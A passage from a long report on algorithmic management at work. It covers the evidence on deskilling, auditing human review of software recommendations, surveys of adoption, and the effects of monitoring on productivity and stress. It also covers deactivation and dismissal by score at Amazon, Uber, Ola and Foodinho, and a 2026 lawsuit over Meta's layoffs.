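To separate the effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising decision-makers instead of cases. Some have the software throughout, some never have it, and others start or stop using it on staggered dates. The software keeps calculating recommendations for everyone and records the ones it hides, so researchers can compare similar cases. In simulations, this design avoided the bias of randomising cases, but its estimates were less precise because there are fewer decision-makers than cases. Ten managers are too few to divide into so many groups, so a company would need to run the test across several warehouses.

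### Loss of skill

Direct evidence that people lose skill after using AI is still scarce. The best-known study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible adenomas on the screen. These are growths that sometimes become cancer. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the study covered 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced the software.

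Before the introduction of AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unassisted procedures (226 of 795). Afterwards, the rate in unassisted procedures was 22.4% (145 of 648). The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

The comparison wasn't randomised, so the patients who had unassisted procedures after the software arrived may have differed from the earlier ones. The season or some other change at the centres may have affected the results. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over years. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, draws the opposite conclusion, citing a study by Okumura and colleagues that it calls a reassuring signal. That study was also observational, so the question remains open.

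A decline in the doctors' unassisted skill may do little harm on an ordinary day if the software is always available and better than they are. It matters a great deal if the organisation expects the doctors to catch the software's mistakes or take over when it fails. The same is true of a warehouse manager whose main job is to notice errors in the list.

The company can test for this. Before it introduces the list, each manager decides twenty closed files without help. Every six months they decide twenty more, with the recommendation hidden. The company should draw each set at random from one large pool, so that the later files aren't harder. For comparison, it should also test managers at a warehouse that doesn't use the software.

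With ten managers who start at about 80% correct, comparing two rounds would reliably detect only a fall of roughly twelve percentage points or more, and would miss an eight-point fall about half the time. Confirming a smaller decline would take several rounds or several warehouses. The World Economic Forum article proposes regular work without the system, much as pilots have to fly without autopilot. Managers would get practice and the company would get data, though the article doesn't measure how much practice is enough.

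### The ethics of planting errors

Putting test files into live work deceives the people who do it, at least briefly. The company can reduce the deception by telling managers that test files exist and roughly how often they occur, without identifying them. It should agree on the rules with workers' representatives beforehand. It should also promise not to discipline anyone for missing a test, because managers who expect punishment will look for tests instead of reading the files.

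The risk to the people affected is more serious. It would be wrong to attach a false recommendation to a real picker's open case, because the manager might follow it and the correction might come too late. A disguised closed file wastes twenty minutes at worst, but even that matters in a hospital, where a doctor reading a test scan keeps a real patient waiting. When time is that short, it is better to run the tests in separate training sessions, even though people may be more alert there than at work.

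Seeding also changes how carefully managers check. If the software is wrong in 1% of cases and the company adds enough tests to raise the error rate managers see to 6%, they have more reason to check. The higher catch rate is a benefit, but it may not last once the tests stop. Managers may also assume that a strange file is only a test and handle a real person's case carelessly, so they need a firm rule to treat every file as real.

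### When the audit becomes a target

Goodhart's law applies to audits as well. If the company sets a minimum override rate, managers can meet it by overriding at random, as Team B in effect did. If it sets a minimum time per file, they will learn to leave files open. If bonuses depend on catching seeded errors, managers will reject more good recommendations to be safe, and they will soon tell each other which files are fake.

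The company can limit this by always reporting the two reliance rates together, changing the seeded errors regularly, and publishing results for the whole team instead of ranking managers. When a result is poor, it should examine the procedure first. For example, if managers miss most scanner faults, the fault log may be too hard to find.

Senior staff have their own reason to game the audit, since a high catch rate helps them defend the system to courts and regulators. They could raise the rate by planting obvious errors. Someone who doesn't answer to the head of the warehouse should therefore choose the test files and take many of them from cases where pickers' appeals have already exposed mistakes.

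## How algorithmic management is used and what it does to work

The warehouse's weekly list is an example of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers, fully or partly in place of a manager. The software need not use AI. The OECD brief *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* even includes tools that only collect data about workers without analysing it.

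### Instructing, monitoring and evaluating

The OECD sorts these tools by whether they instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The warehouse could have all three kinds.

| Function | Tool in the warehouse | What the software does | What it leaves to the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructing | Route planner | Sends each picker to the next shelf through the scanner | Setting limits on weight and distance, and dealing with blocked aisles |
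| Monitoring | Idle-time alert | Reports any gap of more than ten minutes between scans | Finding out why the picker stopped |
| Evaluating | Weekly list | Ranks pickers by items per hour and flags the lowest 5% | Deciding whether anyone deserves a warning |

The route planner determines how far a picker walks, which affects the rate the scanner records and the picker's rank on the list. A manager who reviews the list carefully may still have no way to correct a bad route.

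No manager could review the instructions one by one either. If 1,000 pickers each handle 100 items an hour for 40 hours, the software issues four million instructions a week. The company has to set limits beforehand, as with the AI agent that proposes route changes, but it can also let pickers change an instruction that makes no sense.

### What managers told the OECD

*Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports a telephone survey of 6,047 mid-level managers in six countries, carried out between June and August 2024. Each manager answered for a firm with at least 20 employees. The questions covered 15 tools, from shift scheduling to leaderboards.

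| Firms that use | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one tool | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| Tools that instruct | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Tools that monitor | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Tools that evaluate | about 90% | 35% | 11% |

More than three-quarters of the American managers said their firms had at least ten of the 15 tools. The difference between countries is especially large for software that monitors the content or tone of conversations and messages. In the United States, 55% of firms use it, compared with 6% in Europe and 8% in Japan, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a statement by TUAC, the body that represents trade unions at the OECD. Across all six countries, 14% of firms have tools that punish poor work and 23% have tools that reward good work, so the warehouse's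 list is one of the less common kinds of tool.

Of the managers who used such tools, 60% said their decisions had improved, citing better information, greater speed and more autonomy. But nearly two-thirds had at least one concern. The most common concerns, named by similar shares of managers, were unclear accountability when a decision is wrong (28%), difficulty following the software's logic (27%) and poor protection of workers' health (27%).

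The 60% figure reflects what managers believe about their decisions, and nobody checked whether the decisions were better. A manager who used to spend an hour on a file and now signs after two minutes has more figures and works faster, and may sincerely believe that the decisions are better. The survey also did not ask the people who work under these managers, and managers can't reliably say how the tools affect them. American managers commonly thought the tools reduced bias, while managers in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase.

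Nearly 90% of managers said their firms had at least one safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or a complaints channel. The OECD acknowledges that research is still needed on how well these safeguards work.

### Why estimates of adoption differ

Other surveys give much lower figures. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) cites a 2024 survey of European enterprises that puts adoption at 14.5% of firms, and a Eurobarometer figure of 51.3%. The surveys cover different people and different tools. The OECD's rates are high partly because its definition is so broad that a firm with an electronic time clock can count as a user.

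In October 2026 the European Commission published a Eurobarometer opinion survey of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies. Calea Europeană's *Eurobarometru* reports that 42% already used AI or algorithmic management, mostly on a limited, experimental basis, and another 21% planned to. That category includes firms that use a chatbot to answer customers, so the 42% doesn't measure how many firms manage workers with software.

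Even the figure for monitoring performance is uncertain. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* reports it as 36% of the companies that use these tools, which would be about 15% of all companies surveyed. dpa-AFX's *EU Survey Highlights Growing Use Of AI In European Companies* (2026) reports it as 36% of all companies interviewed.

According to Calea Europeană, 90% of the companies said people make the decisions, and 2% used fully automated systems. The warehouse company could also truthfully say that people make its decisions, so these answers don't show how often people overrule the software when it is wrong. Almost half of employers (49%) said they did not trust AI or automated systems with decisions about staff, although 75% expected the technology to improve the quality of jobs.

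### Monitoring on online platforms

Platforms that sell remote services, such as programming and translation, manage people more intensively. Eurofound (the EU's agency for living and working conditions) and the European Labour Authority surveyed 3,830 online platform workers in 15 countries. In Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026), 78% of them reported time tracking, 67% monitoring of their messages, and 53% monitoring of their screens through screenshots or keystroke logs.

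About a third faced no penalties tied to performance. More than 40% worked under a system of warnings, and between 20% and 27%, depending on the group, used platforms that could immediately suspend or close their accounts for poor work.

Eurofound also sorted the workers by the combination of controls they faced. The largest group, 43%, had heavy monitoring, rankings or points, little choice of tasks, and penalties for poor results. Another 29% had rankings and little choice of tasks but only moderate monitoring. The rest were split evenly between those who chose their tasks but worked under close surveillance and those who faced little control of any kind.

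Even among the software developers and technology consultants, more than half were in the most controlled group. Eurofound suggests that platforms can split professional work into pieces small enough to monitor, so close control is not limited to simple, repetitive tasks.

The percentages describe the people who answered the survey, not platform workers in general. Eurofound's *Online platform work in the European Union* explains that the survey used a convenience sample, meaning the researchers recruited people they could reach instead of drawing them at random. In representative surveys, all platform work, including delivery and taxi services, accounts for 2–5% of employment in the EU.

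### Productivity

Software can raise output without making anyone work faster. INCODING, a research project, compared two German companies. At an industrial company, the system only changed the order of jobs, which improved productivity and made deliveries more punctual without changing how intensively people worked. At a delivery service, an app that matched orders with drivers also raised productivity, but it affected how intensively the drivers worked. The managers denied using the data for discipline, but the works council, which represents employees in a German firm, said managers did so informally.

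Monitoring people is a less dependable way to raise output. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) pooled 94 samples with 23,461 people and found a correlation of −0.01, practically zero, between monitoring and performance. Some workplaces may still benefit, but a company has no reason to assume that monitoring will improve performance.

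Monitoring software produced gains in restaurants. In *Cleaning House* (2015), Pierce, Snow and McAfee studied 392 American restaurants that adopted software to flag suspicious transactions by individual servers. Losses from the theft it could detect fell by 22%, and revenue rose by about 7%. The extra revenue was far larger than the reduction in theft, which suggests that servers put more effort into selling once stealing became risky. The same result is less likely when software flags a slow week in the warehouse, because a slow week, unlike theft, has many innocent explanations.

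### Work intensity and stress

Ravid and colleagues also found a small correlation (0.11) between monitoring and stress. It accounted for only about 1% of the differences in stress between people, but it appeared whatever kind of monitoring employers used. Workers had better attitudes towards monitoring that was more open and less invasive.

Surveys of ordinary workplaces show a similar pattern, with large differences between countries. *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias, 2026) studies how digital monitoring and algorithmic management spread from platforms to conventional jobs. Some forms were associated with less autonomy and more intense work, but almost only in central and eastern EU countries. In western countries the effects were generally neutral.

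They argue that labour-market institutions, such as unions and employment law, explain the contrast. That may be right, but the two regions also differ in their industries and in the jobs where employers use these tools, and a survey taken at one time can't separate these causes.

A Norwegian survey described by FEPS, a think tank linked to Europe's social democratic parties, associated algorithmic management with heavier workloads, more stress, less autonomy and less trust. It also found that much depends on workplace conditions. In Finland, fewer than half of respondents were satisfied with how their employer communicated about algorithms or felt they could influence decisions about them.

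### Injuries under rate targets

Most of the public evidence on speed and injuries in warehouses concerns Amazon. Gutelius and Pinto (*Pain Points*, 2023) surveyed 1,484 of its US warehouse workers, and 41% said they had been injured working there. They recruited respondents through social media advertisements, and injured workers may have been more willing to answer, so the true share could be lower.

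The majority staff of the US Senate's health and labour committee (2024), in *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"*, calculated that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. This alone doesn't prove that rate targets cause injuries, because Amazon's warehouses differ from others in their goods, robots and shift lengths, and companies may differ in how carefully they record minor injuries.

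The committee's more direct evidence was an internal Amazon project called Soteria, which had linked the pace of work to injuries. The project recommended changes that, according to the committee, Amazon did not adopt. Amazon called the committee's report misleading and said that a later internal review had found the project's analysis faulty. It also denies having fixed quotas. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the data, but a company whose own study found a link should at least repeat the study before keeping its targets.

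Data from the invented warehouse alone would probably not be enough to answer the question. With six injuries per 100 pickers a year, the warehouse would record about 60. Chance could easily change that number by 20 from one year to the next, so a real reduction of a quarter, or 15 injuries, might go unnoticed. The company would get a better answer by suspending the list at randomly chosen sites for a year and counting reports of pain and near misses as well as recorded injuries.

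### Schedules and instructions that people can change

Some of the best results come from giving people more control over their hours. Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues ran an experiment in 28 Gap clothing stores in Chicago and San Francisco (*Doing Well by Doing Good*, 2022). All the stores posted schedules two weeks ahead and stopped keeping workers on call. In 19 randomly chosen stores, managers also made shift times more consistent, offered some part-time staff a more dependable number of hours, and added staff at selected busy times. Workers there could use an app to swap shifts without going through a manager.

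Sales in those 19 stores rose by 3.3% and hours of labour fell by 1.8%, so labour productivity rose by about 5.1%. The changes came as a package, so the trial can't show how much the app or any other part contributed. It also did not compare schedules made by software with schedules made by people. But it is good evidence that a store can stay efficient without constantly varying people's hours. Head office had caused much of the instability, for example by changing deliveries and promotions.

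Steadier hours can also improve health. Seattle requires large retail and food-service employers to give two weeks' notice of schedules and to pay extra for late changes. *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty* (Harknett, Schneider and Irwin, 2021) compared workers in Seattle with similar workers in other cities. The law made schedules more predictable, and workers reported better sleep and greater well-being.

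Employers can also learn from cases where workers ignore an instruction. In warehouses run by Alibaba's logistics company, software told packers which size of box to use, but packers sometimes switched to a larger one. In *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used past switches to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and had the software propose a larger box for those from the start. In a randomised test, the switching rate for these packages fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and their average packing time fell by 4.5%.

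The packers knew something about awkward items that the software's volume calculation left out. If the company had disciplined them for using the wrong box, it would have lost the evidence it needed to improve the software. The warehouse could give pickers a "skip this item" button with a short list of reasons, and read the reasons every week.

### The employers' case

Employers argue that software treats people more consistently than a supervisor with favourites, and at least one experiment shows that workers may agree. In *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (2022), Bai, Dai and colleagues randomly divided the pickers in an Alibaba warehouse into two halves for 15 days. One half got their lists of items from a machine, and the other half got them from a person. The pickers who got their lists from the machine considered the process fairer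 and picked about 16–18% more.

The machine only appeared to use an algorithm, so the gain probably came from what the pickers believed about it. A picker who suspects that a supervisor saves the light orders for friends has a reason to put in less effort. The result supports automating assignments where people distrust whoever makes them, but not ranking pickers afterwards. Fifteen days is also too short to show what happens if pickers discover that the machine is unfair too.

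The evidence that monitoring improves safety is stronger where someone acts on the data in person. *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system* (Bell, Taylor and colleagues, 2017) compared three groups of commercial drivers. One got no feedback, one saw a warning light in the cab after a risky manoeuvre, and one had the light and also reviewed the recordings with a supervisor. Risky driving fell significantly more in the coached group than in the group with no feedback, but the light alone made no significant difference.

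Gains can also disappear when the monitoring ends. Staats, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, followed 71 hospital units that used electronic badges to record whether staff washed their hands. Compliance rose considerably at first and later declined. In units that stopped using the system, it fell below its level before monitoring began. Staff may have come to see handwashing as something they did for the badge. A hospital that starts such a scheme therefore needs a plan to keep staff washing their hands without it.

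### The French fine against Amazon

An employer can have a good reason to collect data and still collect too much of it. In December 2023 the CNIL, France's data protection regulator, fined Amazon France Logistique, which runs the company's French warehouses, €32 million. It objected to three indicators that the company calculated from workers' scanners:

- One recorded an error when someone scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one.
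- Another recorded each period of ten minutes or more in which a scanner was inactive.
- The last recorded interruptions of between one and ten minutes.

The CNIL accepted that a business with such heavy demands could use scanner data to run its operations. It objected to measuring interruptions so precisely that workers might have to justify every pause. It also considered keeping all the data and indicators for every worker for 31 days excessive, since real-time data and weekly totals were enough for supervisors to plan work and help people. Part of the fine was for other failings, including poor information for temporary workers and weak security for video surveillance.

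Amazon called the conclusions factually incorrect and reserved the right to appeal, so it is worth checking whether a court has since changed the €32 million fine before citing it. The company said its systems were standard in the industry and necessary for safety, quality and efficiency.

The decision is relevant to the warehouse screen described earlier. A thirteen-week range can be calculated from thirteen weekly averages, so the company can delete most individual scans much sooner. It needs to keep detailed records of any week that may lead to a warning, because the picker may want to use them in their defence. It would be sensible to keep those records until the case and any appeal are over, and not to alert managers to short pauses.

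### Consulting the workers

Workers can often point out excessive measurement before a regulator has to. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) tested whether consultation leads to a better design. Workers from three German manufacturing firms took part in a laboratory experiment with a simulated algorithmic management system. The researchers altered the simulation in ways that affected both productivity and the quality of the work. Workers, managers and works council members then discussed the options and agreed on a design that, in their judgement, kept the productivity gains and improved the workers' jobs.

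This evidence is encouraging but limited. A Social Europe article calling for a right to bargain over such systems under the EU's planned Quality Jobs Act summarises the experiment as finding that consultation "preserved productivity gains while improving job quality". But the experiment was a simulation, and it showed only that participants expected this result. It also covered just three firms in one industry, in a country where works councils have legal rights, so it can't show what would happen in an American warehouse without a union. Milanez calls for further experiments with more participants, sectors and countries.

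In the OECD's employer survey, 63% of firms said they consult, but TUAC points out that these consultations mainly involved managers. Even a works council may be unable to contribute much if none of its members understand the software. INCODING found that in both of its German cases, the council lacked the ability to analyse the technology and influence its design.

Burdin studied European workplaces near the size at which rules on employee representation begin to apply, and found that representation increased the use of digital monitoring. This may be because workers accept monitoring more readily when someone can bargain over its use. In contact centres in Germany and Norway, worker representatives used their collective rights to protect employees' privacy, according to *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services*.

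The warehouse company could copy the German experiment cheaply. It could run last year's records through several versions of the list, for example with and without a correction for heavy orders. It could then show pickers, shift managers and worker representatives how many people each version would have flagged in each aisle. Pickers would need an adviser who understands the software and paid time to study the results. The company would have to run the experiment before signing with a supplier, while it can still change the design.

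## Discipline, dismissal and deactivation by score

A rate target or a rating matters most when someone can lose their work because of it. The last step is dismissal in ordinary employment and deactivation on a platform, which means the company closes or suspends a worker's account and the app stops offering them jobs. Several smaller steps usually come first, and somebody could stop the process at most of them.

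### From a scan to a dismissal

Suppose the warehouse company dismisses any picker who gets three warnings in a year. The table shows what happens to a picker whose scanner was offline for 14 of the 40 hours in one week.

| Stage | What happens | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The scanner loses its connection | A technician who logs the fault the same day |
| Record | The software stores 14 hours without a scan | The picker, if they can see the gap and explain it |
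| Score | The week's rate comes out at 65 items an hour | Whoever maintains the software, by leaving out incomplete weeks |
| Threshold | The picker falls among the lowest fifty | Senior managers can move the line, but nobody looks at individuals here |
| Warning | The shift manager receives the name | The shift manager, by dropping the case |
| Dismissal | A third warning triggers it | A senior manager, if they reopen the earlier warnings |

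The process is much easier to stop near the top of the table. On the day of the fault, the technician knows why there were no scans. Six months later, a senior manager sees three warnings on a personnel record, and each looks like an established fact.

Errors also add up along the way. In the earlier example, 76% of the pickers on the list deserved a warning. If managers signed every letter and errors fell independently, the chance that all three of a picker's warnings were deserved would be

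0.76³ ≈ 0.44

so more than half of the dismissals would rest on at least one undeserved warning. The real figure would probably be lower, because some pickers are weak every week and deserve all three. But even if reviews raised the share of deserved warnings to 90%, the same calculation gives only 73%. Before dismissing anyone, the company should have someone who issued none of the warnings read all three files again. That takes about an hour.

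### Amazon's rates and time off task

Amazon's American warehouses are the best-documented example of discipline and dismissal by score. In *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'* (2019), Colin Lecher of The Verge reported on a letter in which a company lawyer said that the system at a Baltimore warehouse tracked each worker's rate and generated warnings and terminations without input from supervisors. About 300 full-time workers there lost their jobs for low productivity between August 2017 and September 2018.

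Amazon said that supervisors could override the process and denied dismissing anyone through an automatic system. Both accounts can be true if the software writes the warnings and supervisors can cancel them. A warning then stands by default, and the worker depends on a supervisor having the time and a reason to step in. Amazon did not publish the number of warnings that supervisors cancelled, which would show how much the power to override protected workers.

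Amazon also measured "time off task", the time when a worker's scanner showed no activity. *Internal Documents Show Amazon's Dystopian System for Tracking Workers Every Minute of Their Shifts* (Lauren Kaori Gurley, 2022) describes documents from a Staten Island warehouse. A worker could get a written warning for 30 minutes of time off task in one day, and could be dismissed for two hours in one day or for 30 minutes on three days within a year.

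Under a rule like that, one bad day can take a worker from the first disciplinary stage to the last. *The Amazon That Customers Don't See* (Kantor, Weise and Ashford, 2021) reports that Amazon dismissed Dayana Santos after a day when her bus was late and she had to hunt for a workstation. Her scanner recorded the gaps but not the reasons for them. Shortly before the article appeared, Amazon announced that it would average time off task over a longer period. This should reduce dismissals over a single unlucky day, but it doesn't help someone whose workstation is often out of order.

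### Fraud scores at Uber and Ola

Ride-hailing companies use software to look for fraud, such as fake trips or tampering with the app. A driver accused of fraud may lose their account without first receiving a warning, so the review before deactivation may be the only chance to catch a mistake.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on cases drivers had brought against Uber and Ola, an Indian company that then operated in Britain. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions made solely by automated means, and the main question was whether the companies had made such decisions.

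Uber said that its software only detected signs of fraud, that a specialised risk team then investigated, and that it closed an account only if two team members agreed. A lower court accepted this explanation in 2021, but the appeal court did not, because Uber had failed to show that its employees' role was much more than symbolic. Nobody had spoken to the drivers in person before closing their accounts, and Uber had not explained what the employees knew or were qualified to judge.

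Uber described a review procedure, but the court wanted evidence of what the reviewers had done in these drivers' cases. The ruling does not establish that the reviewers did nothing. The court ordered Uber to explain the decisions, and in October 2023 a lower court held that Uber had not fully complied in the cases of two drivers and owed €584,000 in penalties.

The lower court had found that Ola used software alone to deduct money from drivers' pay for trips the software classified as invalid. The appeal court also ordered Ola to explain how it used drivers' earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores" in automated decisions. Both companies argued that disclosure would endanger their trade secrets, but the court thought this did not justify leaving drivers without an explanation.

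A review is especially important for fraud because fraud is presumably rare. Suppose 100 of a company's 10,000 drivers cheat, and its software flags 90 of them and only 1% of the honest drivers. That 1% is 99 drivers, so more than half of the 189 flagged drivers are honest.

Requiring two reviewers to agree can help a great deal if they judge separately on good evidence. Suppose a score wrongly flags about 100 honest drivers, and each reviewer would confirm 20% of those flags. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, about four of these drivers lose their accounts. If the reviewers see the same trip data and draw the same wrong conclusions, about 20 do. A call to the driver might expose an error that both reviewers would otherwise make.

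### How many deactivations are mistaken

Human Rights Watch published some of the few available figures on deactivation in *The Gig Trap* (2025). It surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas, and 40 said a platform had deactivated them. Almost half of those 40 said the company had later cleared them of wrongdoing.

The Human Rights Watch survey was small and covered only Texas. Even if Human Rights Watch had drawn the 40 workers at random, chance could have moved the share it found by about 15 percentage points in either direction. People with a grievance may also have been more willing to take part. *Fired by an App* (2023), a survey of 810 Californian drivers by the Asian Law Caucus and Rideshare Drivers United, found that about two-thirds had been deactivated at least temporarily, more than twice the proportion in Texas. The gap may reflect differences in samples and questions as much as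 differences in the platforms.

To estimate how often it wrongly deactivates workers, a platform would have to give an independent reviewer a random sample of all deactivations, including those that nobody contested. The share of deactivated workers who are later cleared can understate the error rate, because some wrongly deactivated workers never complain or get only a standard refusal when they do. It can also be too high, because a platform may restore correctly deactivated accounts to avoid a dispute.

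Still, if anything close to half of the deactivated workers were innocent, the platforms were closing accounts on weak evidence. Even workers who are eventually reinstated lose days or weeks of income from the platform.

### Ratings at Foodinho

Workers can also lose work gradually without anyone dismissing them. Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the Spanish delivery company Glovo, gave its riders an "excellence score". The score combined feedback from customers and businesses with each rider's record, including work at busy times. Riders with higher scores could book shifts first.

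A low score could therefore perpetuate itself, because a rider who booked late got fewer busy shifts, which made the score harder to raise. No manager had to sign a letter, so there was no obvious moment when a person could have stopped the process. A company that uses such a score needs to watch for riders whose hours fall sharply and have someone find out why.

Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, fined Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021, when it had about 19,000 riders. The company had not explained the system adequately, had no safeguards to ensure accurate and fair results, and gave riders no way to have a person reconsider a decision.

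The regulator investigated again after Sebastian Galassi, a 26-year-old rider, died in a road accident in Florence in 2022. After his death, the company sent him a standard message saying it had deactivated his account for failing to comply with its terms. In November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho a further €5 million. It found that the company still assigned shifts and orders and blocked accounts automatically, without letting riders ask for human intervention or contest these decisions. It also ordered Foodinho to rewrite the messages it sends when it blocks or deactivates an account.

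### The lawsuit over Meta's layoffs

The same dispute about who decides has now reached office work. In April 2026 Meta announced that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce. On 13 July, 26 of the people selected for layoff sued in a federal court in California (Sellers, 2026, *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*). This appears to be the first case against a major American company over the alleged use of AI in layoffs (Carrier Management, 2026).

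The plaintiffs allege that Meta used several internal systems to score, rank and select employees:

- Metamate, an assistant based on a language model, and "second brain" agents trained on employees' own messages and documents.
- Productivity scores based on keystrokes, mouse activity, screen content and browser history.
- Dashboards of AI token use, the measure that some Meta employees had gamed on their unofficial leaderboard.
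- Performance reviews and rankings produced with software's help.

ITPro's *Meta used a ‘constellation of internal artificial intelligence systems’ to target workers* quotes the complaint's claim that the list did not come from "the considered judgment of managers who knew the work".

The 26 Meta employees in the lawsuit had all taken protected leave and had requested or received an adjustment for a disability, according to *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026). The plaintiffs' central claim is that people on medical or family leave could not accumulate many of the scores, and that Meta did not correct for their absence. They say this particularly disadvantaged women, who take more pregnancy and caregiving leave.

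*When Neutral AI Metrics Aren't*, a post by the American law firm Holland & Hart, explains how this could happen unintentionally. A system that counts total output makes weeks of leave look like slow work, much as an offline scanner makes work in the warehouse look slow. Dividing output by the weeks each person worked helps, but it can still be unfair to someone who has just returned, because they may spend the first weeks catching up.

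Some of the allegations do not depend on software. One plaintiff says a manager warned him that taking medical leave would put him on the layoff list. If that is true, the manager's threat was unacceptable even if every score was accurate.

Meta denies the claims and says that people made all the decisions. Linh Doan, a director in its personnel department, stated under oath that business leaders used documented criteria: job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, function, specialised skills and the efficiency of the reporting structure. She said that AI did not select anyone and that no plaintiff was selected because of leave or disability.

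On 17 July Judge William Orrick refused to temporarily halt the layoffs. He found that the claims raised serious questions but that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to win. He also thought the private arbitration required by their contracts could later compensate them for most of their losses. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*, a summary by another law firm, notes a possible exception for four plaintiffs whose visas Meta sponsored, who would have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country. Orrick ordered Meta to explain how it had selected those four.

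In a second declaration, described in IBTimes UK's *How Meta Chose Workers for Layoffs*, Doan said that leaders first chose the parts of the company to cut, grouped employees by level and role, and fixed the criteria before assessing individuals. Doan also said that managers could not depart from those criteria and did not know who had taken leave, and that Meta's activity-monitoring tool started on 22 April, after the selection was under way. One plaintiff lost her job less than two weeks after returning from maternity leave, but Doan said that nearly 40% of her team had also been selected.

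If this account is right, it rebuts the allegation that a program drew up the list, and the date counts against the claim about monitoring data from that tool, but the claim about absence remains unanswered. A manager who doesn't know about an employee's leave can't penalize them for it, but also can't see that a low rating reflects three missing months. And if managers had to apply fixed criteria, the rule people had chosen and the ratings determined much of what happened to each employee.

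The inputs to the ratings therefore matter. According to IBTimes UK, Doan did not say in the second declaration whether AI use had affected them. Meta had already denied using AI usage to review performance or choose people for layoffs, according to Wiessner's *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you*, an analysis for Reuters. The company had earlier told staff that their "AI-driven impact" would count in evaluations, but that could mean the results of their work rather than the number of tokens they used.

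At a hearing on 24 August, Orrick said the plaintiffs were unlikely to get a longer-lasting injunction either. Miller (2026), in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*, reports that the evidence so far had not persuaded Orrick that they would probably succeed. Orrick suggested they pursue their request for an independent audit in arbitration. None of this is a finding on how Meta chose the 8,000.

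### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Uber and Meta both said that people had made the decisions, but the judges treated the claim differently. The Dutch court expected Uber to show what its employees had done. In California, the plaintiffs needed evidence to justify an emergency order, and Judge Orrick observed that "they were not in the rooms where it happened". According to Wiessner, he believed he had to accept Meta's account because the plaintiffs had no evidence to rebut it. Their lawyers reply that Meta holds almost all the relevant information.

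An auditor with access to that information could start with a few records.

| Record | Sign that managers were deciding | Sign that they were approving a list |
|---|---|---|
| Lists before and after managers' changes | Managers added and removed names on the strength of facts the scores left out | The lists are almost identical, even where a score was plainly wrong |
| Time spent | Enough to read the files of people near the line | A few minutes for hundreds of names |
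| Reasons | Specific to each person and written at the time | Stock phrases, or reasons written after the lawsuit |
| Logs of the AI tools | Nobody used the tools to compare staff during the selection | Managers asked the tools to rank or score staff |

If Meta's account is correct, there may be no machine-made list to compare with the final one. The auditor should then look for any earlier drafts and find out who or what produced them. Two identical lists would not by themselves prove that nobody had checked the first, since it may have been accurate. The employees on leave would be the most informative cases, because the auditor could calculate how much an absence had lowered a score and see whether anyone corrected it.

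The auditor also has to test the effect on people who took leave, which requires figures for the whole company. The 26 plaintiffs came together because they had taken leave, so their cases can't show whether people who took leave were more likely to lose their jobs. Suppose 2,000 of 80,000 employees had taken long leave and 280 of them lost their jobs. At the company-wide rate of 10%, about 200 would have lost them, and chance would seldom push the number above 226. The auditor would then compare people in the same teams and at the same job level, in case those who took leave were concentrated in the parts of the company that Meta cut most.

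If the gap remained, the next step would be to recalculate the ratings without the weeks of leave and count how many people would have kept their jobs. The result would matter even if people had made the list without AI, because American law can treat a neutral criterion as discriminatory if it disadvantages a protected group, such as women, more than others and isn't necessary for the job.

The public may never see the result, because arbitration is confidential. Christine Webber, a lawyer who represents employees and is not involved in the case, told Reuters that a worker who proves a system discriminates cannot share that information with colleagues.

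The warehouse can collect this evidence far more easily while it is making its decisions than an auditor can reconstruct it later. Every Friday, before any manager opens the software's list, the warehouse should save a copy that nobody can edit, along with the hours each picker was on leave. The twenty-minute review already records the manager's first view, the final decision and the reason. If a dismissed picker claims that the list decided everything, the company can then produce any files in which it did not.

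## Who answers for the decision and how it can be appealed

A saved list and a written reason can show whether a shift manager really made the decision, but they don't determine who is to blame for a bad warning. Several other people influenced the warning, most of them long before the manager opened the file.

### Dividing the duties

A fair starting rule is that people answer for the errors they could have prevented with the power, information and time they had.

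| Party | What it controls | What it answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The software's design, default settings and documentation | Faults it knew about and did not disclose, and claims of accuracy it never tested |
| Employer or agency | Whether to use the software, with which metric and for what purpose | The rule itself, and any harm from a metric that does not measure good work |
| Senior manager in charge of reviews | Staffing, training, the screen, and the power to suspend the list | Reviews that nobody had time to do properly, and errors that recur every week |
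| Decision-maker (here, the shift manager) | The outcome of one picker's case | Ignoring evidence in the file, favouritism, or a reason that does not hold up |

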